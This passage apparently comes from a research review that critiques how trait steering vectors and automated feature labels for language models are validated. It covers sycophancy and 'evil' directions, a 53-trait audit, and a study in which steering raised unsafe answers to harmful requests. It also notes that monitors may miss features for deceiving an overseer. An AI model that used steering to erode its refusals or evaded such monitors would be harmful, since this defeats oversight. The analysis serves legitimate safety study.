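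Circularity affects Lu and colleagues' main finding less than it affects the individual labels. They looked for the dimension along which the role directions varied most, and in all three models it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to assistant-like roles such as reviewers and consultants. No prompt described this dimension, but the choice of roles could still have influenced it, because a list with many fantastical and assistant-like roles makes the contrast between them more likely to dominate. The three models also received the same prompts, which partly explains their close agreement.

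### What the contrast leaves in and leaves out

Subtraction removes what the two groups of answers share and keeps all their differences. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrast prompts often differ in length, sentence structure, answer format and framing as well as in the intended concept, so the direction may encode these differences too.

Karny and colleagues' positive prompt for empathy, for example, asks for "deep understanding" and "genuine care", while their negative prompt asks for detachment, "focusing only on facts" and dismissing the person's feelings. Because this contrast sets feelings against facts, the resulting direction may partly register how little factual content an answer has. If so, a kind answer that also explained how to claim unemployment benefit would look less empathetic than one that only consoled. They also noticed that shorter prompts received more extreme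 scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

Their validation could not have revealed a problem with the idea of empathy. They had Claude Haiku 3.5 write new prompts that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 5, and checked whether activity along the direction rose with the level. The level accounted for 73 to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy, about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. So the test could fail, and for hallucination it nearly did. But Haiku had also written the contrast prompts. A high figure means that the direction recovers Haiku's idea of the trait from new text by Haiku. (They did choose a judge from another company, to avoid having Haiku assess its own work.)

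Karny and colleagues then used the scores to judge people's predictions. Eighty participants each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. Their predictions differed from the direction's scores on 11 of 15 traits, and the researchers concluded that the participants had misjudged their chatbots. Some surely had, but the researchers had scaled the scores so that 1 stood for the most extreme prompt Haiku had written, and a person who answers "7 out of 10" has no reason to use that scale. To find out whether the predictions or the scores were wrong, the researchers would have needed a separate measure of how the chatbots behaved.

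A direction can also miss part of a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested for this using a human-written theory, the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil. These are harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose self-image is under threat, harm justified by moral ideals, and sadism. After checking GPT-4o's labels against human ones, the researchers had it sort the answers they had used to compute their "evil" direction into these categories. Answers showing threatened self-image or idealism were rare, which the researchers attributed partly to their own extraction prompts.

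This check is useful because it could have shown good coverage, but it found a gap. The gap may matter in practice because a model that does harm out of a conviction that it is right is a plausible safety concern, and few of the examples used to extract this direction show that. The same analysis found that emotional validation was rare in the examples for sycophancy. Both directions still passed the usual test, which is whether adding the direction raises the judge's score for the trait.

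More varied prompts would help, but one direction may not be enough for some traits, because averaging over contexts hides differences in how a trait is expressed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also elicited the "evil" persona with descriptions, dialogues and stories, and found that each format produced somewhat different aspects of it. In one analysis, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in direction to real differences in how a concept is expressed across contexts.

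### PERSONA's checks against circularity

Feng and colleagues are unusual in naming "evaluation circularity" as a concern, by which they mean the risk that a judge departs from human judgement because it is biased or shares tendencies with the steered model. This is narrower than the problem of a shared idea of the trait because it concerns only the last step, judging. Their paper nevertheless varies the generator, the judge and the kind of rater, so readers can see how much each change can reveal.

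They also generated prompts with three Qwen models in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored the resulting directions on PersonalityBench, a benchmark by other researchers with about 90 questions for each Big Five trait. GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 5 for each end of a trait, and the score is the sum of the two ratings, with a maximum of 10. Directions based on Claude's prompts averaged 9.60, compared with 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93 for those based on prompts from Qwen models with about 7, 3 and 1 billion parameters.

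Feng and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on one proprietary model. That seems right, since even the smallest generator produced directions that worked well. However, their claim that it is the best training-free method depends on the generator. Two rival methods scored 9.43 on the same benchmark, below the result with Claude but above all three results with Qwen.

This check makes it unlikely that the directions work only because of quirks of Claude's phrasing. The benchmark's questions and scoring instructions also come from outside the project. But all the generators started from the same ten descriptions. If a description is one-sided, a different generator will write prompts with the same bias.

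Three judges, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the same steered answers at four steering strengths. For every trait and strength, their average scores were within 3.4 points of one another on a 100-point scale, so one company's judge was not inflating the results. But judges can disagree about many individual answers and still produce similar averages. All three also used the same rubric, and judges from different developers may make the same mistakes even without a shared rubric.

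The strongest of their checks compared two model judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude, with human experts. Three experts with doctorates in AI and sociology rated 200 answers, 20 for each trait, without knowing how strongly each answer had been steered. The judges rated the same answers. For each trait, the correlation between a judge's ratings and the experts' average was between 0.87 and 0.94. On a scale from 1 to 5, the overall average was 3.28 for both judges and 3.29 for the experts.

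The experts and the judges again shared a rubric, but it differed from the one used in extraction. The rubric included the trait's name and Big Five dimension but little explanation of what the trait meant, so the experts must have relied largely on their own understanding. GPT-4o adapted the questions from items in a standard human questionnaire. The experts' ratings are outside evidence that steering produces answers people recognise as nervous, careless or outgoing.

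The correlations may still overstate how well the judges would do on ordinary answers. The answers were split evenly among four steering strengths. In the earlier tests, the average "nervous" score ran from 6.6 at the weakest setting to 96.8 at the strongest. When many of the answers are that far apart, raters' scores will correlate highly even if the raters disagree about borderline answers.

Geng and colleagues, who also used this procedure when comparing trait directions with human ratings, set a harder task. They showed people 100 answers and both ends of the relevant scale, without saying which end the model had been told to act out. People could choose either end or "hard to tell". Any two people agreed on 76% of the answers on average, and the judge agreed with people on 73%. These figures can't be compared with correlations, but they suggest that even people find it difficult to recognise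 a trait without a hint.

Feng and colleagues' experts knew from the rubric which trait to look for. They rated how much of it was present, and nobody asked them what else had changed. If the "nervous" direction also made answers confused, the experts could all agree that the answers were nervous, and the confusion would go unrecorded.

There are signs of such overlap in the directions' cosine similarities. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones (at right angles), and −1 for opposite ones. "Calm" and "dependable" have a similarity of 0.75, and "outgoing" and "careless" 0.64, although the abstract describes the directions as approximately orthogonal. Feng and colleagues think the network has absorbed cultural stereotypes, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. Alternatively, the generator may have written the stereotypes into its prompts.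 Directions from human-written prompts would help distinguish between these explanations.

They tested whether the overlap interferes with steering. Adding the "nervous" direction at full strength raised the nervous score by 83.8 points and the careless score by only 15.4. Increasing "compassionate" while holding "outgoing" fixed changed agreeableness by about five points per step and extraversion by about half a point. They did not report this test for "calm" and "dependable", the pair with the greatest overlap. The result would have been hard to interpret, because the unsteered model already scored above 93 on both.

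None of these checks tests the descriptions. Feng and colleagues describe "self-interested" as competitive, sceptical and direct, and its opposite, "compassionate", as cooperative, trusting and keen on harmony. Someone studying sycophancy would count scepticism and directness in a model's favour, and might see a strong wish for harmony as part of the problem. Changing the generator or the judge won't resolve this, and neither will having experts rate the answers for compassion. A better test would extract a direction from a second description, written by people with a different view of the trait, and check whether it matches the first.

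### Testing a direction before its effects

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, by contrast, first asked whether each direction for an occupational role represented that role well, and only then whether it changed the model's answers. They cite Cronbach and Meehl and Campbell and Fiske for this distinction. Following the same logic, they tested whether a direction stayed the same when they repeated the measurement and whether it differed from the directions for similar things.

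Each role's direction was the model's activity under the role prompt minus its activity under its default prompt, on the same question. The model answered the same 90 questions in every role, 15 from that role's field and 75 from the fields of the other roles. If it had answered only legal questions as a lawyer, the resulting direction would represent the subject of law as much as the role of lawyer.

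Repeated extraction gave nearly the same direction each time. The researchers also chose roles that would be hard to tell apart. A mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporate law know much the same things but have different outlooks, and the law professor and a general professor share an outlook but not a field. The directions for the lawyer and the law professor were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. All 30 extractions for each role were closer to that role's average than to any other role's average.

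They then built separate directions from the on-topic and off-topic questions. If a direction captured only subject matter, the two versions should have little in common. In Qwen, the average similarity between the two versions was 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. In Llama it was 0.77 and 0.55, so the roles were less distinct. For the cashier in Llama, the off-topic version pointed to the right role in as few as 10% of extractions. A researcher could test sycophancy the same way by comparing a direction extracted from political questions with one extracted from mathematics questions.

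In the steering experiments, they used a random direction of the same size as a control, because any large push to a network's activity will change its answers somehow. In Qwen, steering with the role direction raised the share of answers that were fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%, while random directions made no clear difference. When the judge scored the answers with the rubrics for all six roles, the rise was mostly in the role they had steered towards.

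In another test, the judge had to identify which of the six roles an answer sounded like, without knowing the intended one. It chose the right role for 36.9% of the steered answers and 17.0% of the unsteered ones, where chance is 16.7%. On off-topic questions, it was right for only 25.3% of the steered answers. This test is better than asking how lawyerly an answer sounds, because the judge can be wrong. It would also suit PERSONA, because a judge that often mistook "calm" answers for "dependable" ones would reveal an overlap that rating each trait separately would not show.

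Llama's directions barely steered the model, even though they passed nearly all the tests of stability and separation. Its success rate rose slightly, and only when the model always chose its most likely next word. A wider search tried 103 combinations of layer and strength in Llama, and none raised its average role score above the unsteered level. In Qwen, 37 of 70 combinations did. A direction for writing in French, built the same way, worked in Qwen but failed in Llama, so the problem was not specific to roles.

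Sampedro Mazon and colleagues do not know the cause. They note that Chen and colleagues steered the same Llama model successfully, using contrast prompts for both the trait and its opposite, so the weakness may come from their own set-up.

Their study itself depends on a single judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which did all the scoring and also chose among six roles when given the rubric for each. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge on 77.6%. The tests of stability and separation depend less on the judge because it only selects and weights the answers used in them.

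The study also found that between 36% and 84% of each role direction, measured by squared length, lay along a single direction that all six roles shared. In Qwen, steering with only the role-specific part gave most of the gain (16.9 points, against 22.8 for the whole direction). So the label "lawyer" can describe only part of a direction, even when steering with that direction has the effect the label suggests.

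### Different directions, the same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that passing every test and steering the model well doesn't show that a direction is where the model represents the trait, because many other directions would have the same effect.

For small changes, adding a direction *v* to a layer's activity changes the model's output by roughly *Jv*, where *J* is a table of numbers for how sensitive each output is to each part of the activity. If another direction *v*₀ has no effect on the output, then *Jv*₀ = 0. It follows that *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*, so steering with *v* + *v*₀ has the same effect as steering with *v*. The same is true if any multiple of *v*₀ is added, so infinitely many directions steer the model equally well. For example, if a layer's activity consists of two numbers and only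 the first affects the output, (4, 0) and (4, 7) are equally good steering directions.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction that has no effect on any prompt, and it is unclear whether real models contain one. To estimate how much of the activity is inert in this way, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured activity across 200 prompts and found that it varied noticeably along only 57 to 139 dimensions. But 200 prompts cannot reveal more than 200 dimensions, and Llama's activity has 4,096. They also acknowledge not having shown that the dimensions with little variation are the ones without effect.

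Their experiments support a somewhat different conclusion. For five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, they extracted directions from a Llama and a Qwen model and then added random directions at right angles to them. Small pre-trained classifiers scored the answers for the trait. The additions changed the scores with average effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, both below the 0.2 cutoff they use for a negligible effect.

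The output did change, however. In Qwen, an addition of the same size as the original direction changed the model's next-token scores 85 to 105% as much as steering did. In Llama, it changed them 54 to 84% as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the direction with a random one changed these scores even more. Geometry partly explains this. Two unrelated directions of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, while adding a perpendicular direction of length 1 moves the activity by only 1, which suggests that the addition would have about 0.71 times the effect of the replacement. In Qwen, the ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

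The additions therefore had effects that the trait scores did not capture. This is arguably worse than exact equivalence for anyone who wants to name a direction, because two directions could both pass as "politeness" on a politeness test and differ considerably in what else they do to the model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared directions extracted in two ways, by taking the usual difference of averages and by taking the dimension along which activity varied most. The two directions were often close to perpendicular, with similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with them produced trait scores that differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Because this comparison is between two sets of steered answers, the differences would also be small if neither direction had moved the trait much.

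Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for the same point. They extracted directions from OLMo 3 7B, an open model, at many stages of its training. The earliest directions were more than 70 degrees away from the direction for the same trait at the end of pretraining (a cosine similarity of only about 0.3). These early directions could still steer the finished model towards the trait, although later ones generally had a stronger effect.

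None of this conflicts with the stability that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found, because a fixed recipe can return the same direction thirty times even if many other directions would have worked equally well. Repeatability shows that the recipe is reliable, and successful steering shows that the direction has an effect, but neither shows that the model relies on that direction when it gives polite or sycophantic answers without steering. The safest name for a direction is therefore a description of its origin, such as "the difference between answers to these two sets of prompts", although such names are likely too clumsy to be used for 240 traits.

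The choice among equivalent directions matters when researchers use a direction to detect a trait instead of to steer. Karny and colleagues' interface does this by measuring how far a model's activity extends along the direction. The two directions from before, (4, 0) and (4, 7), steer identically if only the first number affects the output, but for an activity of (1, −3) they give readings of 1 and about −2.1. An auditor using the first direction would report that the trait is present, while one using the second would report its opposite. They could not determine which reading is right through steering experiments. They would need examples that people had labelled for the trait, to see which direction sorts them correctly.

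## An audit of 53 traits in two open-weight models

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026), Winston Zeng, Ali Emami and Jinho Choi used trait directions to audit two models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each of 53 traits, they asked whether a model shows the trait by default, shows it only when pushed, or resists showing it.

Seventeen of the traits describe a clinician talking with a patient, such as empathy and excessive validation. Nineteen are general, including sycophancy, sarcasm and the Big Five. Eight describe a teacher of young children, and nine describe an AI agent at work, such as being resourceful or ethical. Zeng and colleagues extracted a direction for each trait from prompted answers in the usual way, then added it to the model's activations at five strengths and several layers.

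### Three labels from two numbers

Each label depends on two numbers. The baseline is the average score, from 0 to 100, that a judge model gives the unsteered model's answers for the trait. The gain is the average rise in that score at the greatest steering strength:

gain = (1/*n*) Σ [*s*(*l*, 2.5) − *s*(*l*, 0)]

Here *s*(*l*, *α*) is the average score when the researchers steer layer *l* with strength *α*, and the sum runs over the *n* layers they tried, usually five to seven.

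| Label | Baseline | Gain | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | The model shows the trait by default |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | The model shows it when pushed |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less | The model resists it |

A trait also counts as intractable if the researchers cannot get usable examples of it from the model. No label covers a trait with a baseline above 70 and a gain above 10.

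The table below gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order. One generic trait has no result for gpt-oss-20b because the model would not act it out.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
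| Agentic (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

All nine agentic traits were natural in both models, as were most of the teaching traits, except for creative or playful and, in Qwen, passionate. Qwen's largest gains were for hyperbole (42.3 points), impoliteness (40.8), rigid adherence to protocol (39.3) and hallucination (38.6). Zeng and colleagues conclude that models show by default the traits their developers trained them towards, and that steering mostly brings out the traits those defaults exclude.

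Part of this pattern follows from the scale, which ends at 100. A trait with a baseline of 90 or more cannot gain more than 10 points, so the audit will always classify it as natural. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports the same limit for openness, which already scored near the top in unsteered models. Measuring each gain as a share of the remaining distance to 100 would sometimes reverse the order. For example, a rise from 80 to 88 covers 40% of that distance and a rise from 20 to 40 covers 25%, but the audit would call the first trait natural and the second steerable.

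The gain can also be low because of how the researchers measured it. A direction that adds 45 points at one layer and nothing at four others has an average gain of 9, so a trait with a low baseline would count as intractable. Using only the greatest strength may also understate the gain. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that trait scores usually rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell. A trait that peaks early could therefore look resistant at full strength.

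Some of the gains were negative. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27.4 points, and steering towards emotional containment (staying steady when a patient is distressed) lowered that score by 15.4. Zeng and colleagues list both traits as natural because they count any gain below 10, including a negative one, as natural. But a faulty direction would give the same result. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that directions computed from average differences pushed the wrong way at most layers on three of four tasks.

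### The judge is one of the audited models

gpt-oss-20b scored every answer in the audit, including its own. Its interpretation of each trait therefore affected both models' baselines and gains, and the labels based on them. For example, if it treats mentioning rules and risks as ethical behaviour, it may both write answers that mention them and give those answers high scores.

Zeng and colleagues checked the judge against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which Chen and colleagues had previously compared with human raters. Zeng's team steered a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, towards evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and had both judges score its answers. The two judges' scores rose and fell similarly across layers and steering strengths.

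Because a third model wrote the answers, neither judge had to score its own. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out the most concerning case, in which a model judges its own answers. The check also covers only three traits, all undesirable, while most of the traits labeled natural are desirable. Similar curves are also weaker evidence of agreement than matching labels. If one judge scored every answer eight points higher than the other, their curves would have the same shape, but for a trait with a small gain, one judge could measure a baseline of 66 and label it intractable while the other measured 74 and labeled it natural.

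Both judges come from OpenAI, so they may share errors. Zeng and colleagues say that when gpt-oss-20b scores its own answers, ruling out correlated bias would require an independent judge.

In a broader check, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a judge from another developer, DeepSeek, to repeat the extraction of the directions they had traced through pretraining for all four of their traits. For each trait, the directions obtained with the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, so changing the judge hardly affected them. This is weaker evidence that absolute scores, such as the audit's baselines, would also hold up under a different judge.

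### What one psychologist added

The audit's main evidence from outside the models comes from a board-certified psychologist who had not seen the results. The psychologist marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Of these 17, the same six were natural in both models: empathy, noticing strain in the relationship with the patient, emotional containment, owning up to mistakes, epistemic humility and trustworthiness. The psychologist had marked all six as desirable. The seventh desirable trait, an exploratory stance (roughly, asking open questions before drawing conclusions), was not natural in either model, and the psychologist called it desirable only in moderation. The map therefore matched the psychologist on 16 of 17 traits.

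The text describes the other 11 traits (the exploratory stance and the ten undesirable traits) as steerable, but the results table lists one of them as intractable in each model. The intractable trait differs between the models, so at least one of the two must be a trait that the psychologist called undesirable. The figure of 16 is still correct if it is a comparison of natural traits with all the others, which is probably what Zeng and colleagues meant.

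Chance is a poor explanation for the match. If six of the 17 traits were picked at random as the natural ones, all six would be among the seven desirable traits about once in 1,800 tries. But the psychologist had little room to disagree, because names such as "excessive validation", "over-pathologizing" and "boundary-violating" already imply that the trait is bad. Zeng and colleagues also group exactly the six natural traits under "desirable interactional norms" when they justify their list. The psychologist's opinion therefore adds little, except on the directive and exploratory stances, which Zeng and colleagues treat as neither good nor bad.

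A more serious limit is that the psychologist rated traits, not the models' answers. A judge model might give any competent, friendly answer high scores for traits that sound good and low scores for traits that sound bad. (A single overall impression of this kind seemed to guide the judges in Rehani and colleagues' study of sycophancy.) The resulting map would match the psychologist's ratings just as well, even if clinicians who read the answers found that the models often reassured patients too early. The ratings are also only one person's opinion, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, and a second psychologist might have classified the two stances differently.

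### Questions that ask for the trait

The baseline, which is meant to show how a model behaves without intervention, depends heavily on the questions. Zeng and colleagues print their instructions for generating the questions, which call for ones "that could potentially trigger responses exhibiting the given trait". One of the questions for humour is "Tell me a joke." A question for "opportunistic" describes a stalled task and a useful new file, and ends with "How would you pivot?" A question for "goal-oriented" describes a research project drifting into side topics, and ends with "How should you re-center the work?"

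Almost any cooperative answer to these questions will show the trait, so the nine natural agentic traits may reflect the questions as much as the models' habits. The models can describe a resourceful or ethical course of action when asked, but they might behave differently as agents halfway through a long task, with nobody hinting at what to do.

The questions don't guarantee a high score, though. Similar questions for undesirable traits mostly produced low baselines. A patient who is thinking of cutting off a friend and asks "Am I right to do that?" is inviting excessive validation, but a model can answer well without flattering the patient. In contrast, a good answer to a question about a stalled task has to be resourceful. This uneven bias pushes desirable traits towards the natural label, which is the same pattern that Zeng and colleagues attribute to training.

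Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested their steered models on separate questions that were closer to neutral. One question for humour was how a character would explain the way a refrigerator keeps things cold. A joke in reply to that is much better evidence of a humorous disposition. The audit could include a version of this test with little extra work, by having the judge score answers for traits other than the one the question targets. If a model still scored above 70 for curiosity on questions written for patience, curiosity would be a default in the ordinary sense.

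### A screen that shares its baseline with the answer key

A full sweep of layers and strengths takes roughly 10 to 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor, so Zeng and colleagues propose a quicker screen. An auditor runs the unsteered model on 20 to 40 questions and labels the trait natural if the baseline is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to produce examples, and steerable otherwise. The screen gave the same label as the full sweep for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%). Giving every trait the model's most common label would have matched the full sweep for 53% of traits in Qwen and 56% in gpt-oss-20b.

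The published rule guarantees much of this agreement, because the full sweep uses the same baseline and cutoff. The two methods can't disagree about a trait with a baseline of 90 or more. Neither can classify a trait with a baseline below 70 as natural, so the only open question is whether steering adds ten points. A fairer test of the screen would leave out the high-baseline traits and report how often the rest turned out to be steerable.

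The reported errors do not fit the published rule. In nine cases, four in Qwen and five in gpt-oss-20b, the screen predicted "steerable" but the full sweep labelled the trait "natural". The screen predicts "steerable" only when the baseline is below 70, and the rule assigns "natural" only at 70 or above, so these cases should not occur. The tenth error concerned optimism in gpt-oss-20b, where the trait had a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3. Zeng and colleagues count the trait as steerable, although these values fit none of their labels. They also report that moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed no labels, even though six traits had baselines within five points of 70.

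All of this would make sense if, in practice, the gain had mostly decided whether a trait was classed as natural or steerable. The screen's agreement would then be less circular than the rule implies, since it would show that traits with low baselines do tend to respond to steering, partly because their scores have more room to rise. But the natural group would also include traits that the models do not strongly show by default. Another possibility is that the screen used a noisier baseline from fewer questions. That might explain some of the errors in Qwen, but in gpt-oss-20b only one trait had a baseline within five points of the cutoff.

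If the gain did determine the labels, its cutoff matters a great deal. When Zeng and colleagues moved the cutoff to 5 or 15, up to ten of the 53 traits changed label in each model. They describe the labels as a coarse partition and advise against relying on the label for any single trait.

The labels also affect a later result. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen towards each of the 171 possible pairs of generic traits. In 40 pairs, which they call destructive, both traits scored more than 20 points below their best scores when steered alone. Every destructive pair consisted of two steerable traits, so they conclude that natural traits act as anchors. But only three generic traits were natural in Qwen, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from those three.

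The definitions of "dominant" and "destructive" pairs also overlap. A pair counts as dominant if one trait stays at 50 or above while the other falls by more than 20. If a natural trait drops from 95 to 70 and its partner from 80 to 30, the pair meets both definitions. Natural traits start high, so they are likely to stay above 50. If the researchers checked for dominance first, they may have left some of these pairs out of the destructive group.

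### Random and shuffled directions

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not steer with random directions or with directions computed from shuffled labels. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used random directions to control for general disturbance of the network.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both controls on their four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). They steered with random directions at the same strength as the real ones. They also took the answers used to compute each real direction, flipped each answer's label with a probability of one half, and recomputed the difference of averages. This kept the texts the same but no longer sorted them by whether they showed the trait. Both controls had effects near zero, while the real directions had effects three to ten times larger. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score slightly, while the real direction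 raised it by up to 42.5 points.

These results make it likely that many of the audit's large gains are also specific to their traits. Hallucination, which was not among the four traits, is a harder case because a damaged model may well make things up. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting. Across all their behaviours, steering also cut average relevance scores from about 80 to 44 and coherence scores from about 88 to 49. Steering in a random direction would help show how much of a hallucination gain comes from general damage. It would also help explain why some trait scores fell. Steering towards empathy lowered gpt-oss-20b's empathy score by 8.4 points, and if random directions lowered it as much, the fall would not be specific to the empathy direction.

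### Prompting and steering give different pictures

Zeng and colleagues argue that prompting reveals only "surface compliance" and use steering to look beneath it. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using the same personas. They gave four models 25 personas defined by Big Five traits, through a written instruction and, for all but the neutral persona, also through steering. They tested the models on about 380 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, classified the answers. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers, excluding the neutral persona.

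| Model | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

An auditor would judge Llama the safest of the four models from prompting alone, but by far the least safe from steering alone.

The contrast between prompting and steering was greatest for a persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness. In Llama, it gave unsafe answers to 3.7% of requests when prompted and 81.8% when steered. For a persona low in conscientiousness, the share fell from 41.4% when prompted to 29.5% when steered. Li and colleagues checked whether they had steered too hard. A judge model rated how strongly each persona came across in answers to everyday questions. Of the five steering strengths they tried, the one used in the main experiment came closest to prompting overall. The match was weakest for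 the conscientious and agreeable persona, but in a separate test at five strengths, that persona always gave unsafe answers at least as often as the one low in conscientiousness.

The broader claim that steering reverses the ranking of personas has weaker support. Across 24 personas in Llama, the rank correlation between the two methods was −0.37, which is not clearly different from zero (*p* = 0.074).

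It is also unclear how much of the effect the personas cause. Steering Llama towards high extraversion produced 48.0% unsafe answers, and steering it towards low extraversion produced 62.5%, compared with about 4% for the neutral persona. If extraversion were responsible, steering in opposite directions should have opposite effects. Steering towards either end of each of the other four traits also raised the rate. Some of the effect therefore probably comes from general damage to the model's ability to refuse, and Li and colleagues did not use random directions to estimate how much. Damage does not explain everything, because the rates for single traits ranged from 8.7% for high neuroticism to 81.0% for high openness.

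The difference between steering and prompting matters for the audit's "intractable" label, because a small steering gain doesn't show that a trait is hard to elicit. Bas and Novak found that steering produced personality traits in Llama about as well as prompting, with average scores of 90.8 for steering and 87.9 for prompting. For public figures such as Marie Curie, however, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. An audit based on steering could therefore underestimate how easily any user can bring out a persona with one sentence. Zeng and colleagues already collect answers to trait-promoting prompts when they extract each direction. Publishing those answers' scores beside the baseline and the gain would show which traits a user can bring out by prompting alone.

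## Labels for a network's internal features, written and scored by models

To find a trait direction, researchers start with a word such as "sycophantic" and look for internal activity that fits it. In automated interpretability, they start with a unit inside the network, collect texts that activate it, and have a language model (the explainer) write a feature label for what those texts have in common. An auditor can then search thousands of labels for "flattery" or "deception" and monitor or alter the matching units.

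A second model, the scorer, tests each label by using it to predict where the unit will be active in some texts. The label's score measures how closely these predictions match the recorded activity.

These labels can be checked against the network's recorded activity, whereas the audit of 53 traits had no such check. The activity comes from the network under study, and neither the explainer nor the scorer can alter it, so a label can fail even if both models would rate it highly. But the label "flattery" is useful to an auditor only if the network has learned something about flattery, and accurate predictions of where a unit is active don't establish that.

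### Writing and scoring a label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with the activity of one neuron in GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model, and GPT-4 wrote a label for the neuron. The same GPT-4 model then used the label to predict the neuron's activity, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

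Most neurons are hard to label because they are active in contexts that have little in common. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many simpler features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to respond to one thing more consistently than a neuron does.

A single sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open pipeline that they say would label a million features for about $200. The explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote each label after reading 40 short passages with the tokens that activated the feature marked. In one example, the passages included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the label described prepositions and verbs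 of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

They compared the original scoring method, simulation, with several cheaper ones, including detection and fuzzing:

| Method | What the scorer predicts | What chance looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the feature is active on each token | A correlation of 0 |
| Detection | Whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
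| Fuzzing | Whether the tokens marked in a passage are the active ones | 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The methods catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on the word "return" only in writing about investments, and its label is "the word return". The label will score well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right word in each passage. It will score worse on detection, because the scorer will also expect activity in a story about soldiers returning home. Simulation reveals little about false alarms because it usually concentrates on passages where the feature is active, which Paulo and colleagues estimate make up less than 0.01% of the relevant ones.

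The choice of examples also affects the label. When the explainer saw only the passages where a feature was most active, its labels were often specific and accurate for those passages but didn't fit passages with weaker activity. Drawing examples evenly from every level of activity sometimes made the labels too vague to be useful. Some features received no examples because they were never active in the sampled text. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, this was true of 15% of features over ten million tokens of general web text, but only 1% in text closer to the training data. A feature that responds only to rare situations, such as an attempt to deceive an overseer, could easily go unlabeled.

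A label based on input text can also miss a feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, little better than chance. They therefore added intervention scoring, which turns a feature up while the model writes and measures whether the scorer assigns the label a higher probability given the resulting text than given ordinary text. This measure is closer to what an auditor needs before using a feature to change a model's behaviour.

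### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can test a scoring method by applying it where there should be little to find, much as they can give a judge of text a null case. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to networks with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open models built for research, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with three versions that could not have learned to process language:

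- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same average and spread as the trained weights;
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the network's input and output.

A fourth version, the control, was the trained model with each token's input replaced by fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input each time it occurred. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on all the versions, drew 100 features from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels.

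In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, labels for the random networks scored lower than those for the trained ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

Llama both wrote the labels and used them, but agreement with itself was not enough to produce a high score. If it had been, the control would have scored well too.

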